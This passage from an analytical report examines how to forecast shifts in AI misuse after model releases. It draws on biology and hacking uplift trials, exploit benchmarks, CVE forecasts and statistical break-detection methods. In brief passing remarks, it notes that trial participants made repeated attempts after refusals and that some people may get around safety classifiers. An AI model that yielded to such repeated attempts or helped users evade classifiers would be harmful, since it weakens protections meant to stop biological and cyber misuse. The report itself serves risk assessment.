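One likely reason is that laboratory work requires skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Another likely reason is that the novices had to work out what to ask. In most written tests, an expert has already put the problem into precise words, but a novice whose cells are dying may not know which detail matters. The models also gave wrong answers on a task analysing genetic sequences, and a novice can't easily recognise such mistakes. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

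Scoring also affects the measured uplift. A written test gives credit for each correct answer, while the laboratory trial's main outcome required completing three difficult tasks in a row. A model that helps a little with every step can raise written scores considerably even if almost no one completes all three tasks.

### Trained biologists with stronger models

Anthropic's later trials tested people who already had a PhD. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people with Claude Opus 4.6. People using the older Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial averaged 5.6, fewer than those with Opus 4.6, but they had an extra day. Every protocol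 had at least one critical failure.

We cannot tell from these averages how much the chance of success changed. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be about 0.03% with Opus 4.6 and 0.7% with Mythos Preview, a 27-fold increase. But if nobody could avoid one particular failure with either model, the chance would be zero with both.

An exercise with Claude Mythos 5 gave stronger evidence that AI can replace specialist knowledge. Anthropic asked six pairs to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Each pair had a biologist and an expert in using language models, and three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three pairs with one. The work took 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

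If specialist knowledge made no difference, pairs without a specialist would take the top two places 20% of the time. The result fits Anthropic's interpretation that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six pairs are too few to establish it. Every pair used the model, so the exercise did not measure uplift directly.

Small samples remained a problem in the evaluation of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released later in 2026. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed for a new chemical or biological weapon. But it noted that some evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of the results.

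### A hacking trial that aged quickly

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND asked 157 people to complete three simulated cyberattacks, and half of the participants had AI to help them. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical experience. Most of the trial's uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

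Novices benefited most on the first questions, which suggests that AI mainly helped them get started. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts to get an answer.

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code had solved all the same challenges in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the person running it supplied no meaningful hacking knowledge. Anthropic had released both models in February, so the trial was out of date about three months before RAND published it.

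A forecaster who relied on the trial alone would have expected little change just when tasks that nearly everyone had failed became easy. But the retest did not involve a group of novices, and the practice systems had no defenders to notice and respond to an attack. The retest therefore shows that the models had passed a threshold in the laboratory, but not how much more successful real offenders became.

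People still made a large difference in a more open-ended test. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) paired 40 people by their experience in penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to explore the same simulated network.

Participants with AI found more genuine weaknesses and got into more machines than those without it, although the best individual score came from someone without AI. When the same AI agent worked alone, it failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine, so in this case a test of the model alone would have underestimated what people could do with it. Participants with AI also attacked more machines they had no permission to test, which is a fault in a professional but something a criminal would have no reason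 to avoid.

### Exploit tests before attackers had access

Anthropic's exploit tests, reported in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), compared Mythos Preview with earlier models on three sets of known flaws. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to do something the software should not allow. The tests had no human participants.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
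|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | Ran its own code in 21 cases | None for any other model in the same setup |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws in widely used software | 157 successes with the intended flaw | 15 for Opus 4.6 |
| SCONE-bench, 12 flawed cryptocurrency contracts | $35 million in simulated theft | About $20 million for the next best model |

Performance improved on every test, by factors ranging from less than two to more than twenty. A forecaster who wanted a single number for the improvement between models would have to decide which test most resembled the attackers' work. ExploitBench gives the model the patch that fixes the flaw, so it resembles the work of an attacker who studies security updates. ExploitGym also supplies details of the flaw, and the comparison in the table was run with some security defences turned off.

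AISI's independent tests supported the same conclusion. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview, already the first model to finish the 32-step attack described earlier, became the first to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. Capabilities kept improving, and in September Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal hacking tests.

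Defenders had these results as a warning before ordinary attackers had Mythos Preview, but it was uncertain when those attackers would have a model as capable. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to become widely available in 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027. If Cisco Talos is right that GPT-5.5 was as capable, such a model had already been available for a month. The size of the threat was also uncertain. Successes on ExploitGym rose tenfold from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but known exploitation of vulnerabilities rose much less in the following months.

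### From uplift to a count

The factors behind a misuse count can also turn uplift into an expected number of cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 actors make two attempts a year each, 5% of attempts succeed, and 30% of successes enter the record:

2,000 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 60 observed successes a year

A new model then doubles the success rate to 10% for the fifth of actors who use it. Those 400 actors now have 80 successes a year and the other 1,600 still have 160. The record will contain 30% of the 240, or 72. More generally, if a share s of actors uses the model and their relative uplift is u, then

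new count ÷ old count = 1 + s × (u − 1)

Here that is 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2. A model that doubles its users' success produces a break of only 20%.

Such a break is hard to detect. Even if the average stayed at 60, a year with 72 or more observed successes would happen by chance about once in 14 years. With one false alarm in 520 weeks, the simple delay formula gives a detection time of about five and a half years, while Siegmund's more accurate approximation gives about a year and a half. At its recent pace, Anthropic alone would release about ten more models in that year and a half.

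The table shows how the result depends on uplift and adoption. All the numbers are invented, and the delays assume weekly monitoring, independent cases and a CUSUM designed for the size of increase that occurs.

| Share of actors using the model | Relative uplift | Observed successes a year | Time to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 65 | Almost 4 years |
| 20% | 2 | 72 | 1.5 years |
| 20% | 4 | 96 | 4 to 5 months |
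| 60% | 2 | 96 | 4 to 5 months |

Tripling the number of users has the same effect here as raising the uplift from 2 to 4. An uplift trial can help estimate the uplift, but it doesn't measure the number of users.

Even the second column is uncertain. With the laboratory trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and adoption still at 20%, the formula gives an expected count between 57 and 79. A count that averages 60 would usually fall between 45 and 75 without any change.

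The analyst must also decide whether absolute or relative uplift carries over to real offenders. Suppose a trial raises volunteers' success from 10% to 20%, but offenders start at 5%. If the relative uplift carries over, offenders reach 10%, and the record shows 72 successes. If the absolute uplift carries over, they reach 15%, and the record shows 84. The trials don't establish a general rule. Absolute uplift was similar for growing cells in the laboratory and answering biology questions, at about 14 and 12 points, but relative uplift was a factor of 1.25 for the first and about 3.5 for the second.

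### What breaks the calculation

Volunteers differ from offenders. Most participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates paid by the hour. An offender may be more skilled, have help or be willing to spend years on one attack. According to Paskov and colleagues, most studies recruit whoever is easy to reach through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach. The average uplift among these people could be too high or too low for offenders, and it may miss the few who could cause the most harm.

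Users are changing as well. A person who barely used a chatbot in 2025 may be good at directing AI agents a year later, so the same model could provide more uplift in a new trial. It also becomes harder to keep a control group from using AI as the technology spreads into search engines and other everyday tools.

Because of safeguards, the model tested in a trial can differ from the one offenders can use. Anthropic ran its biology trials without safeguards to measure the most the model could do. It then released Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that pass restricted biology requests to an older Opus model. On those requests, Fable 5 gives roughly the older model's uplift to anyone who can't get around the classifiers. The trial results are a better guide to the uplift for someone who steals the unprotected model.

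Uplift measured against the internet can also overstate a break, because offenders who already use AI gain only the difference between the old model and the new one. Anthropic measured an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4 and, in an earlier round, 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so someone who switched from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 would gain a factor of about 1.65. Applying the full 2.53 at the release of Opus 4 would count the earlier model's contribution twice. Mythos Preview's system card measures risk relative to the tools available in 2023, which makes sense for judging total risk but would exaggerate the break at any one release.

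Researchers must also choose which model to test. Participants in the laboratory trial gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result describes a mixture of models. Freezing the set of models would have made the result easier to interpret but outdated sooner. A trial can take months to run and months more to publish, and RAND's experience shows how much can change in that time.

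The largest unknown is what offenders will choose to do. Researchers can randomly assign access to a model, but not criminal intent. Volunteers use the model because the study asks them to, whereas the dark-web banking community described earlier did not mention AI until 18 months after ChatGPT's release. A model might also attract people who would otherwise never have attempted the crime. If 400 new actors joined those in the example and used the model with the same 10% success rate, the observed count would rise from 72 to 96, although the uplift per attempt would be unchanged.

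Companies could measure adoption and uplift together by releasing a model in stages. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest phased rollouts and natural experiments alongside ordinary trials. If a company opened access in randomly chosen regions first, an analyst could compare misuse there with misuse in the regions that didn't have access yet. This comparison would cover real offenders using the real product, although some would get around the regional limits. The analyst would also have results only after the misuse had begun.

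### When there are no events to count

For a rare catastrophe, such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people, there may be no series to monitor. Suppose such attacks happen independently at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance of none in n years is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so after n years without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

λ ≤ 3/n

Thirty years without an attack would rule out a rate above one attack every ten years with 95% confidence, but it would not distinguish a rate of one attack every 50 years from one every 5,000 years.

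The bound is even weaker after a model release, because the years before anyone had the model no longer count. If no attacks occur in the first eight months of access, the bound is 3 ÷ 0.67, or about 4.5 attacks a year, a rate so high that we could rule it out without any data.

A few years without an attack would also give us almost no evidence about whether the release had raised the risk. If the true rate doubled from one attack in 100 years to one in 50, the chance of four years without an attack would fall only from 96% to 92%. A single attack would be more informative, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

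Estimates of these risks therefore have to rely mostly on uplift evidence, along with judgements about how many people might attempt an attack. To work out the added risk, we also have to multiply the relative uplift by a starting rate. Doubling a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds far less danger than doubling one of 1 in 100, and we can't learn from any trial which of these is closer to the truth. In 2025, an uplift trial with no more than 30 participants contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

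## Have forecasts anticipated the effects of releases?

Forecasters have underestimated some effects of recent AI progress and overestimated others. They expected about half as many published vulnerabilities in 2026 as there will probably be, and most expected models to take at least five years longer than they did to match top virologists on a difficult test. But they expected AI to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did.

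None of these forecasts was about misuse itself. A CVE usually means that a defender has found and reported a flaw, and the volunteers in a laboratory trial are not offenders. The forecasts are still useful because they included numbers or dates that we can compare with what happened.

### FIRST's forecast for 2026

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecasts the number of new CVEs each year. On 11 February 2026, FIRST (2026) predicted a median of 59,427 for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. The median was close to a persistence forecast of about 57,500, which assumes that CVEs would grow by 20% again, as they did from 2024 to 2025 by Epoch AI's count.

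The year's total will probably end above FIRST's forecast interval. Epoch AI had counted 109,348 CVEs by 5 December. At November's average of 574 a day, the total will pass FIRST's upper limit of 117,673 around 20 December and finish near 124,000. It will stay inside the interval only if the daily rate falls by at least 44%. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a higher count from VulnCheck, which had reached 100,222 on 13 November. At the same pace, that count would pass the upper limit about a week earlier.

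The interval was too wide to guide many decisions, with an upper end nearly four times its lower end. If the forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it gave a 34% chance that 2026 would have fewer CVEs than 2025, when FIRST counted 49,972. Yet the same press release announced that 2026 would be the first year with more than 50,000. Éireann Leverett, who leads the forecasting team, said that a company preparing for 100,000 vulnerabilities needs a different strategy from one that expects 30,000. The interval ran from almost exactly 30,000 to well above 100,000, so a company could not use it to choose between those strategies.

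It is also unclear how unlikely FIRST considered the present outcome. A 90% interval normally leaves a 5% chance of exceeding its upper limit, but in Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), Leverett put the chance of exceeding 118,000 at 10%. A single miss at either probability would not prove the method wrong, but the 2025 total also ended almost exactly at the upper limit of that year's forecast, about 50,000.

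FIRST's longer-term forecast looks even further off. Its median for 2027 was 51,018, and organisations published 49,146 CVEs from September to November 2026 alone.

### Was the forecast already 46% too low in April?

Reports in June said that CVEs were running 46.3% above FIRST's forecast. The figure comes from *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, in which Gamblin (2026), another member of FIRST's forecasting team, compared the 20,293 CVEs published from January to April with an expected 13,873.

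The expected figure is part of a series of monthly figures that adds up to only 43,757 for the year. Gamblin attributes that total to FIRST's February forecast and does not mention the median of 59,427. The two numbers may come from different models, since FIRST said it had used a new model designed to show the range of possible outcomes.

The average daily rate from January to April would have produced about 61,700 CVEs in a full year, only 4% more than the median forecast of 59,427, so the headline forecast was doing well until the end of April. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, put the 46.3% next to that median, as though CVEs were running 46.3% above the forecast. At that rate, the year would have been heading for about 87,000.

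About a third of the 6,420 CVEs above Gamblin's path were above it only because the path was lower than the 2025 count. Organisations published about 15,900 CVEs in the same four months of 2025, and the path was 13% below that. Repeating the 2025 figures would have given a better forecast.

The remaining two-thirds, about 4,350 CVEs, was growth since 2025. Two organisations' increases add up to almost exactly that number:

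- GitHub, which hosts software projects, went from 785 CVEs to 4,313. It had expanded its team and was assigning CVE numbers to older security advisories that lacked them.
- VulnCheck went from 26 to 837. It assigns numbers to flaws that no other organisation has claimed.

Among all other organisations, increases and decreases roughly cancelled out.

Claude Mythos Preview accounts for little of the excess over Gamblin's path. Two-thirds of the excess arose before April, and the model was announced on 7 April. Some of Anthropic's partners were already using the model in March, but Gamblin reports only 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers in 2026 by early May. Mozilla, which was searching Firefox with Anthropic's models, published 103 more CVEs than a year earlier.

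If Gamblin is right, much of the early 476% rise at GitHub came from cataloguing flaws that people already knew about. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) lists that rise among the signs that AI had made bugs easy to find.

### The update that missed the surge

FIRST raised its projection to about 66,000 in June. Gamblin's page gives the exact figure as 65,632 and explains that it comes from exponential smoothing, a method that gives recent data more weight than older data. In its simplest form, the method updates its estimate of the current level with each new count:

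new level = α × latest count + (1 − α) × old level

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher α makes the estimate respond faster. More elaborate versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern. All of them adjust to a break only through the counts that follow it, so their forecasts lag.

The table compares the projections with Epoch AI's counts.

| Month in 2026 | Gamblin's February path | Revised projection | CVEs published | Excess over revised projection |
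|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,782 | 5,326 | 6,824 | 28% |
| June | 3,655 | 5,498 | 7,815 | 42% |
| July | 3,821 | 5,761 | 9,756 | 69% |
| August | 3,750 | 5,499 | 12,252 | 123% |
| September | 3,690 | 5,736 | 14,922 | 160% |
| October | 3,790 | 5,784 | 17,001 | 194% |
| November | 3,520 | 5,593 | 17,223 | 208% |

The revision raised the expected level but allowed for almost no further growth. It used data only to the end of April, and by the time news of it appeared in mid-June, May's count had already exceeded the revised forecast by 28%. The year's total passed 66,000 in mid-September.

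AI probably contributed much more to this miss than to the excess in April. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching was driving "a majority of what we're seeing", Cornelißen reports. VulnCheck credits only 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and Cornelißen attributes the rest to the many researchers and companies that search code with AI tools. Organisations were also still clearing backlogs, and the counts don't show how much each cause contributed.

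FIRST's forecasters knew about the new models when they published the update. According to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), they described how Mythos could find bugs far faster than people alone. Gamblin had correctly written in May that AI-assisted auditing would become "structurally significant" in the second half of the year, but the projection assumed that the existing publication pattern would continue, and Gamblin warned only that the total might turn out lower. The forecasters had relevant information in time, which is one of Castle, Fawcett and Hendry's six conditions for forecasting a break, but their model did not use it.

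Using it would not have been simple. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic had said by 22 May that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity bugs, not all of them public. If FIRST had added 10,000 CVEs to its projection, the year's count would still have passed the higher figure in early October. A better forecast would also have had to account for other companies' models and for all the people who would start searching for bugs.

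The update's claim about dangerous flaws is more relevant to misuse. FIRST's forecasters argued that the number of flaws that were on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities or had an estimated chance of exploitation above 10% had grown little. Gamblin expected only 47 of the 7,773 CVEs that GitHub would publish from May to December to meet either criterion. CISA added flaws to its list at close to the earlier rate until July but faster from August, so the claim described the first half of the year better than it predicted the autumn.

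### A sound forecast with the wrong date

A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if some event occurs first, such as a model reaching a particular ability. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study that used this approach. The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people.

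The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems with experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to match that team until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

A forecaster can combine conditional estimates into an overall forecast:

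P(E) = P(C) × P(E if C) + [1 − P(C)] × P(E if not C)

Here E is the epidemic and C is the condition that AI matches the top team by early 2026. Suppose a forecaster gives C a 10% chance and estimates the risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if C is met and 0.17% if it isn't. The overall forecast is then 0.10 × 1.5% + 0.90 × 0.17%, or about 0.3%. Once a model meets the condition, the forecast should rise to 1.5%. A forecaster who still believes C is years away will stay at 0.3%, which is five times too low, even if the conditional estimate of 1.5% is exactly right.

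The formula also implies that a forecaster with these two estimates must have put the probability of the condition, P(C), at 20% or less, because 0.20 × 1.5% already equals the whole 0.3%. This limit applies to any one person's estimates, but not necessarily to the medians of a group.

We don't know whether 1.5% was a good estimate. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes another survey that the same institute ran no earlier than August 2025, when o3 had already met the condition. The median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The participants and the exact question were different, but the second question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the answer, if anything.

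Many of these people may not have known that a model had met the condition. They may also have expected safeguards to limit the danger. In the first study, the median expert estimated a risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. People may also judge an ability to be more alarming when it is hypothetical than after a model has it, which would be a bigger problem for conditional forecasting.

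A year without such an epidemic is very likely at either level of risk, so waiting for 2028 will not settle the question. The date of the capability is the only part of this forecast that we can score with much confidence.

### Predicting an uplift trial

Parry and colleagues also asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of Active Site's laboratory trial before it was known. The table shows each group's median forecast of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks. The last column divides the median with AI by the median without it, which gives only a rough idea of the uplift each group expected.

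| Group | Without AI | With AI | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

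The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed with AI. A success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes among the 77 people with AI, but only 4 succeeded. The trial does not show that they were wrong about relative uplift, because its 95% interval for relative uplift is wide and includes 2.3. The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the furthest off, but their forecast of relative uplift was the smallest and the closest to the trial's estimate. Relative uplift may matter more to an analyst who is forecasting a break and already knows how often offenders succeed without the new model.

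The two biology surveys suggest that forecasters can't correct for past errors just by expecting everything to happen sooner. Models reached a high score on a virology test much earlier than most participants expected, but they helped novices in a laboratory less than expected.

The trial's result changed the forecasts of danger only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents also predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. In a trial of the same size, those forecasts correspond to about 5 and 8 successes, a difference that would be hard to detect.

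### Predictions that are hard to score

Many warnings about AI-enabled attacks contain no number or deadline. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst in Google's threat group, said in September that AI-assisted discovery and exploitation would keep growing in the short to medium term, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. This may well be true, but the prediction would fit a rise of 5%, a rise of 500%, or a temporary fall followed by a rise.

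In October, DefectDojo, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, called the surge in CVEs "the new normal". The company did not specify a level, so it could claim to be right whether the monthly count stays at 17,000, doubles or falls to 12,000. It also wrote that October was on pace for more than 17,000 CVEs. Epoch AI counted 17,001 for the month, but the prediction was easy because DefectDojo had already counted 13,932 by 25 October.

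A prediction can include a number and still be ambiguous. KnowBe4's *100,000+ New Vulnerabilities This Year and Most Will Be Zero-Days Exploited Faster* correctly predicted that the 2026 total would pass 100,000, but the "most" in its title can be read two ways. If it means most of the new vulnerabilities, the prediction is badly wrong, because Google counted only about 11 exploited zero-days a month from January to August. If it means most of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, Google's figures support it, since zero-days made up about 60% of those.

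A similar problem affects Cheng and colleagues' forecast that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available between November 2026 and May 2027. DefectDojo dates the commercial release of Mythos-class models to June. If "widely available" includes models with safeguards that block harmful requests, the forecast was at least four months too late. If it means models that offenders can use without those safeguards, the forecast's accuracy depends on whether any open-weight model was as capable, and at which tasks.

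## How can a forecast take account of a release before the data do?

A forecaster can wait until misuse changes and then adapt quickly, but her forecast will still lag. She can also assign a higher probability to a break on the day misusers gain access to a new model, and she can estimate how large the break would be. These last two methods can anticipate a break, but their accuracy depends on the assumptions behind them.

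### Adapting after a break

The simplest way to adapt is an intercept correction, which adds a forecasting model's latest error to its next forecasts. Suppose the model forecasts 20 reports a week and the first count after a release is 31. The error is 11, so the corrected forecast for the following week is 31.

Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, showed that this removes the bias after a jump in level, provided the jump has already happened. The cost, as with a persistence forecast, is that the variance of the forecast errors at least doubles. For a forecast one week ahead, the expected squared error is

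without correction: noise variance + jump²

with correction: 2 × noise variance

The correction therefore helps only if the jump is larger than one standard deviation of the noise. With a noise variance of 20, it reduces the expected squared error from 120 to 40 after a jump of 10 but increases it from 24 to 40 after a jump of 2.

Clements and Hendry tested the method on British wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated a model on data up to 1979 and used it to forecast from then to early 1993, a period in which the old relationships between the three no longer held. The table shows their results for hourly earnings.

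| Correction | Average overestimate, 1 year ahead | Standard deviation of errors | Average overestimate, 3 years ahead | Standard deviation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 3.8% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Latest error | 0.9% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 12.2% |
| Average of last four errors | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.1% | 8.0% |

Adding the latest error made the three-year-ahead forecasts worse overall, because their errors became much more variable. Adding the average of four errors worked better at both horizons. With weekly misuse counts, though, that average would take four weeks to fully reflect a jump.

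A forecaster who re-estimates her model has to decide how much data from before the break to keep. Dropping all of it seems natural, but Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that this is often a mistake. Old data bias the forecast but also reduce its variance. If the forecast is just an average and the noise is equally large before and after the break, the best share of old weeks in the average is

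share = noise variance / (2 × weeks since the break × jump²)

Four weeks after a rise from 20 to 22, this gives 20 / (2 × 4 × 4), or about 63%, so she should average the four new weeks with about seven old ones. After a rise to 30, the share is 2.5%, so she should use only the new weeks.

Pesaran and Timmermann also found that old data are more useful if the noise increases at the break, as it usually does when counts rise. But the formula requires the date and size of the break, which are hardest to estimate when the break is small, which is also when old data would help most. They suggest averaging forecasts made with windows of different lengths, so that the break doesn't have to be dated.

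Their analysis assumes that no new break will occur in the next period, which a forecaster can't assume just before a major release.

### Raising the hazard on an access date

In Bayesian online changepoint detection, the hazard is the prior chance of a break at each step. Adams and MacKay allowed it to vary with the time since the last break. A forecaster with a release calendar can make it vary with the date instead, setting it high in weeks when a group of misusers gains access and low in other weeks. The rest of the weekly update stays the same.

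The idea of adding outside information is much older than this algorithm. *Subjective intervention in formal models*, a 1989 paper on Bayesian forecasting, argued that users must be able to adjust a model for events it doesn't cover.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse runs at 20 reports a week and might jump to 30 when a model becomes available. One forecaster uses the calendar and gives the jump a 30% chance, so she immediately forecasts 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 23. Another ignores the calendar and gives it a chance of 1 in 52, as for any other week. Both then update their odds using each week's count x:

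new odds = old odds × 1.5^x × e^(−10)

The product of the last two factors is how many times more probable the count is with an average of 30 than with an average of 20. It is 8.7 for a count of 30 and 0.15 for a count of 20. The table shows what happens if the average jumps and each count is exactly 30. For simplicity, both forecasters consider only a break at the release.

| | Probability, with calendar | Forecast | Probability, without calendar | Forecast |
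|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 30% | 23.0 | 2% | 20.2 |
| After one week | 79% | 27.9 | 15% | 21.5 |
| After two weeks | 97% | 29.7 | 60% | 26.0 |
| After three weeks | Over 99% | 30.0 | 93% | 29.3 |

If nothing changes and the first count is 20, the forecaster who used the calendar lowers her probability of a change to 6% and her forecast to 20.6, so her error is small and brief.

Her advantage when the jump does happen is also brief. The difference between the two starting odds is worth as much evidence as 1.4 weeks of data at the new level, so using the calendar lets her detect a large break a week or two sooner. For a rise from 20 to 22, the same head start is worth about 32 weeks of data because each week's count provides little evidence, but for most of that time her conclusion would rest on her initial guess.

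The head start also shrinks if she is unsure when the break will come. If she spreads the 30% evenly over six weeks, the hazard is 5% a week and the head start falls to about half a week. If she spreads it over three months, the hazard is 2.3% a week, hardly more than the 1.9% for a forecaster with no release calendar.

The hazards should also add up to a plausible number of breaks. If a series has about one break a year, there are six major releases a year, and every break happens at a release, the average hazard per release is 1 in 6, or about 17%. A forecaster who uses 30% needs a reason to think this release is more dangerous than most.

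### Estimating the size of the break

The example assumed that misuse would either stay at 20 or jump to 30. A more realistic forecast would assign probabilities to many possible jump sizes, based on uplift evidence, past releases or both.

Uplift trials are usually too slow to repeat for every model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using earlier trials to estimate how uplift depends on benchmark scores:

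uplift = β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

Researchers could then predict a new model's uplift from its scores and reserve human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. But there are few trials for estimating the coefficients, and those trials measured different tasks. The formula would also have to extrapolate for a model that scores far above its predecessors, and such models are the most likely to cause a break.

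Forecasters have to combine even a good estimate of uplift with the number of offenders and attempts. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how benchmark scores would affect each of these factors. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability of success. Their disagreement also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks.

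Past releases provide a more direct guide to the size of a break. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) develops a hierarchical model, which assumes that parameters such as the level after each break come from a common distribution. If past values were close together, the next one will probably be close to them, and the more they varied, the wider the range of the forecast. The model also uses the time between past breaks to estimate when the next will come. It forecast US Treasury bill rates better than methods that ignored future breaks, particularly over long horizons.

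The same idea can apply to the effects of releases. Suppose five past releases multiplied reports of some abuse by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5 (again invented). Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the effect is a rise of 12%, which would take 20 reports a week to about 22. But with only five releases, the 95% range for the next effect runs from a fall of 38% to a doubling, or about 12 to 41 reports a week. If uplift evidence suggested a rise of 40% for the new model, and the forecaster trusted both sources equally, she would forecast about 25 reports a week.

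A forecaster can also give more weight to the past events that most resemble the new one. Wang and Eck (2026), in *postshock*, describe software that does this:

adjusted forecast = ordinary forecast + weighted average of the effects of past shocks

In one example, they forecast the share price of the oil company ConocoPhillips for 9 March 2020, using five shocks from 2008 and 2014. The software weighted each shock by how closely market conditions before it resembled those of March 2020, and gave three of the five no weight. The adjustment cut the forecast error from 10.7 to 5.0, capturing about half of the fall in price.

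In another example, the forecast depended heavily on which past events were used. Wang and Eck forecast the volatility of a fund of US financial shares for the day after the 2016 presidential election. Three different lists of earlier elections and Brexit news gave forecasts of 0.23, 0.78 and 1.52 in the same units, and the observed value was 1.75. Wang and Eck present these examples as illustrations of the software, not as evidence that the method generally improves forecasts.

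Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, found a more striking improvement in forecasts of US inflation, which averaged 6.93% in 2021. A standard model with data up to December 2020 predicted about 3.5%. Adding the model's errors from 1978 and 1979, during an earlier surge, raised the forecast to 6.83%. Unlike an ordinary intercept correction, this one could be applied before the model had made any new errors.

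Stevanović argues that a forecaster could have chosen the 1970s as a comparison in real time, because supply chains were already strained and commodity prices were rising. But he made the comparison after inflation had surged. In December 2020 a forecaster could also have chosen the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when inflation stayed low. To judge the method, we would need to know how often similar analogies predicted surges that never came.

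### Why past releases are a weak guide

Comparable releases are too few to estimate even the chance of a break well. If two of six past releases led to a break, the 95% interval for the underlying chance runs from 4% to 78%. Adding more releases helps only if they are alike. ChatGPT gave the public a new kind of tool, Grok's image feature made one abuse almost effortless, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Averaging their effects would not help much in predicting the effect of the next model.

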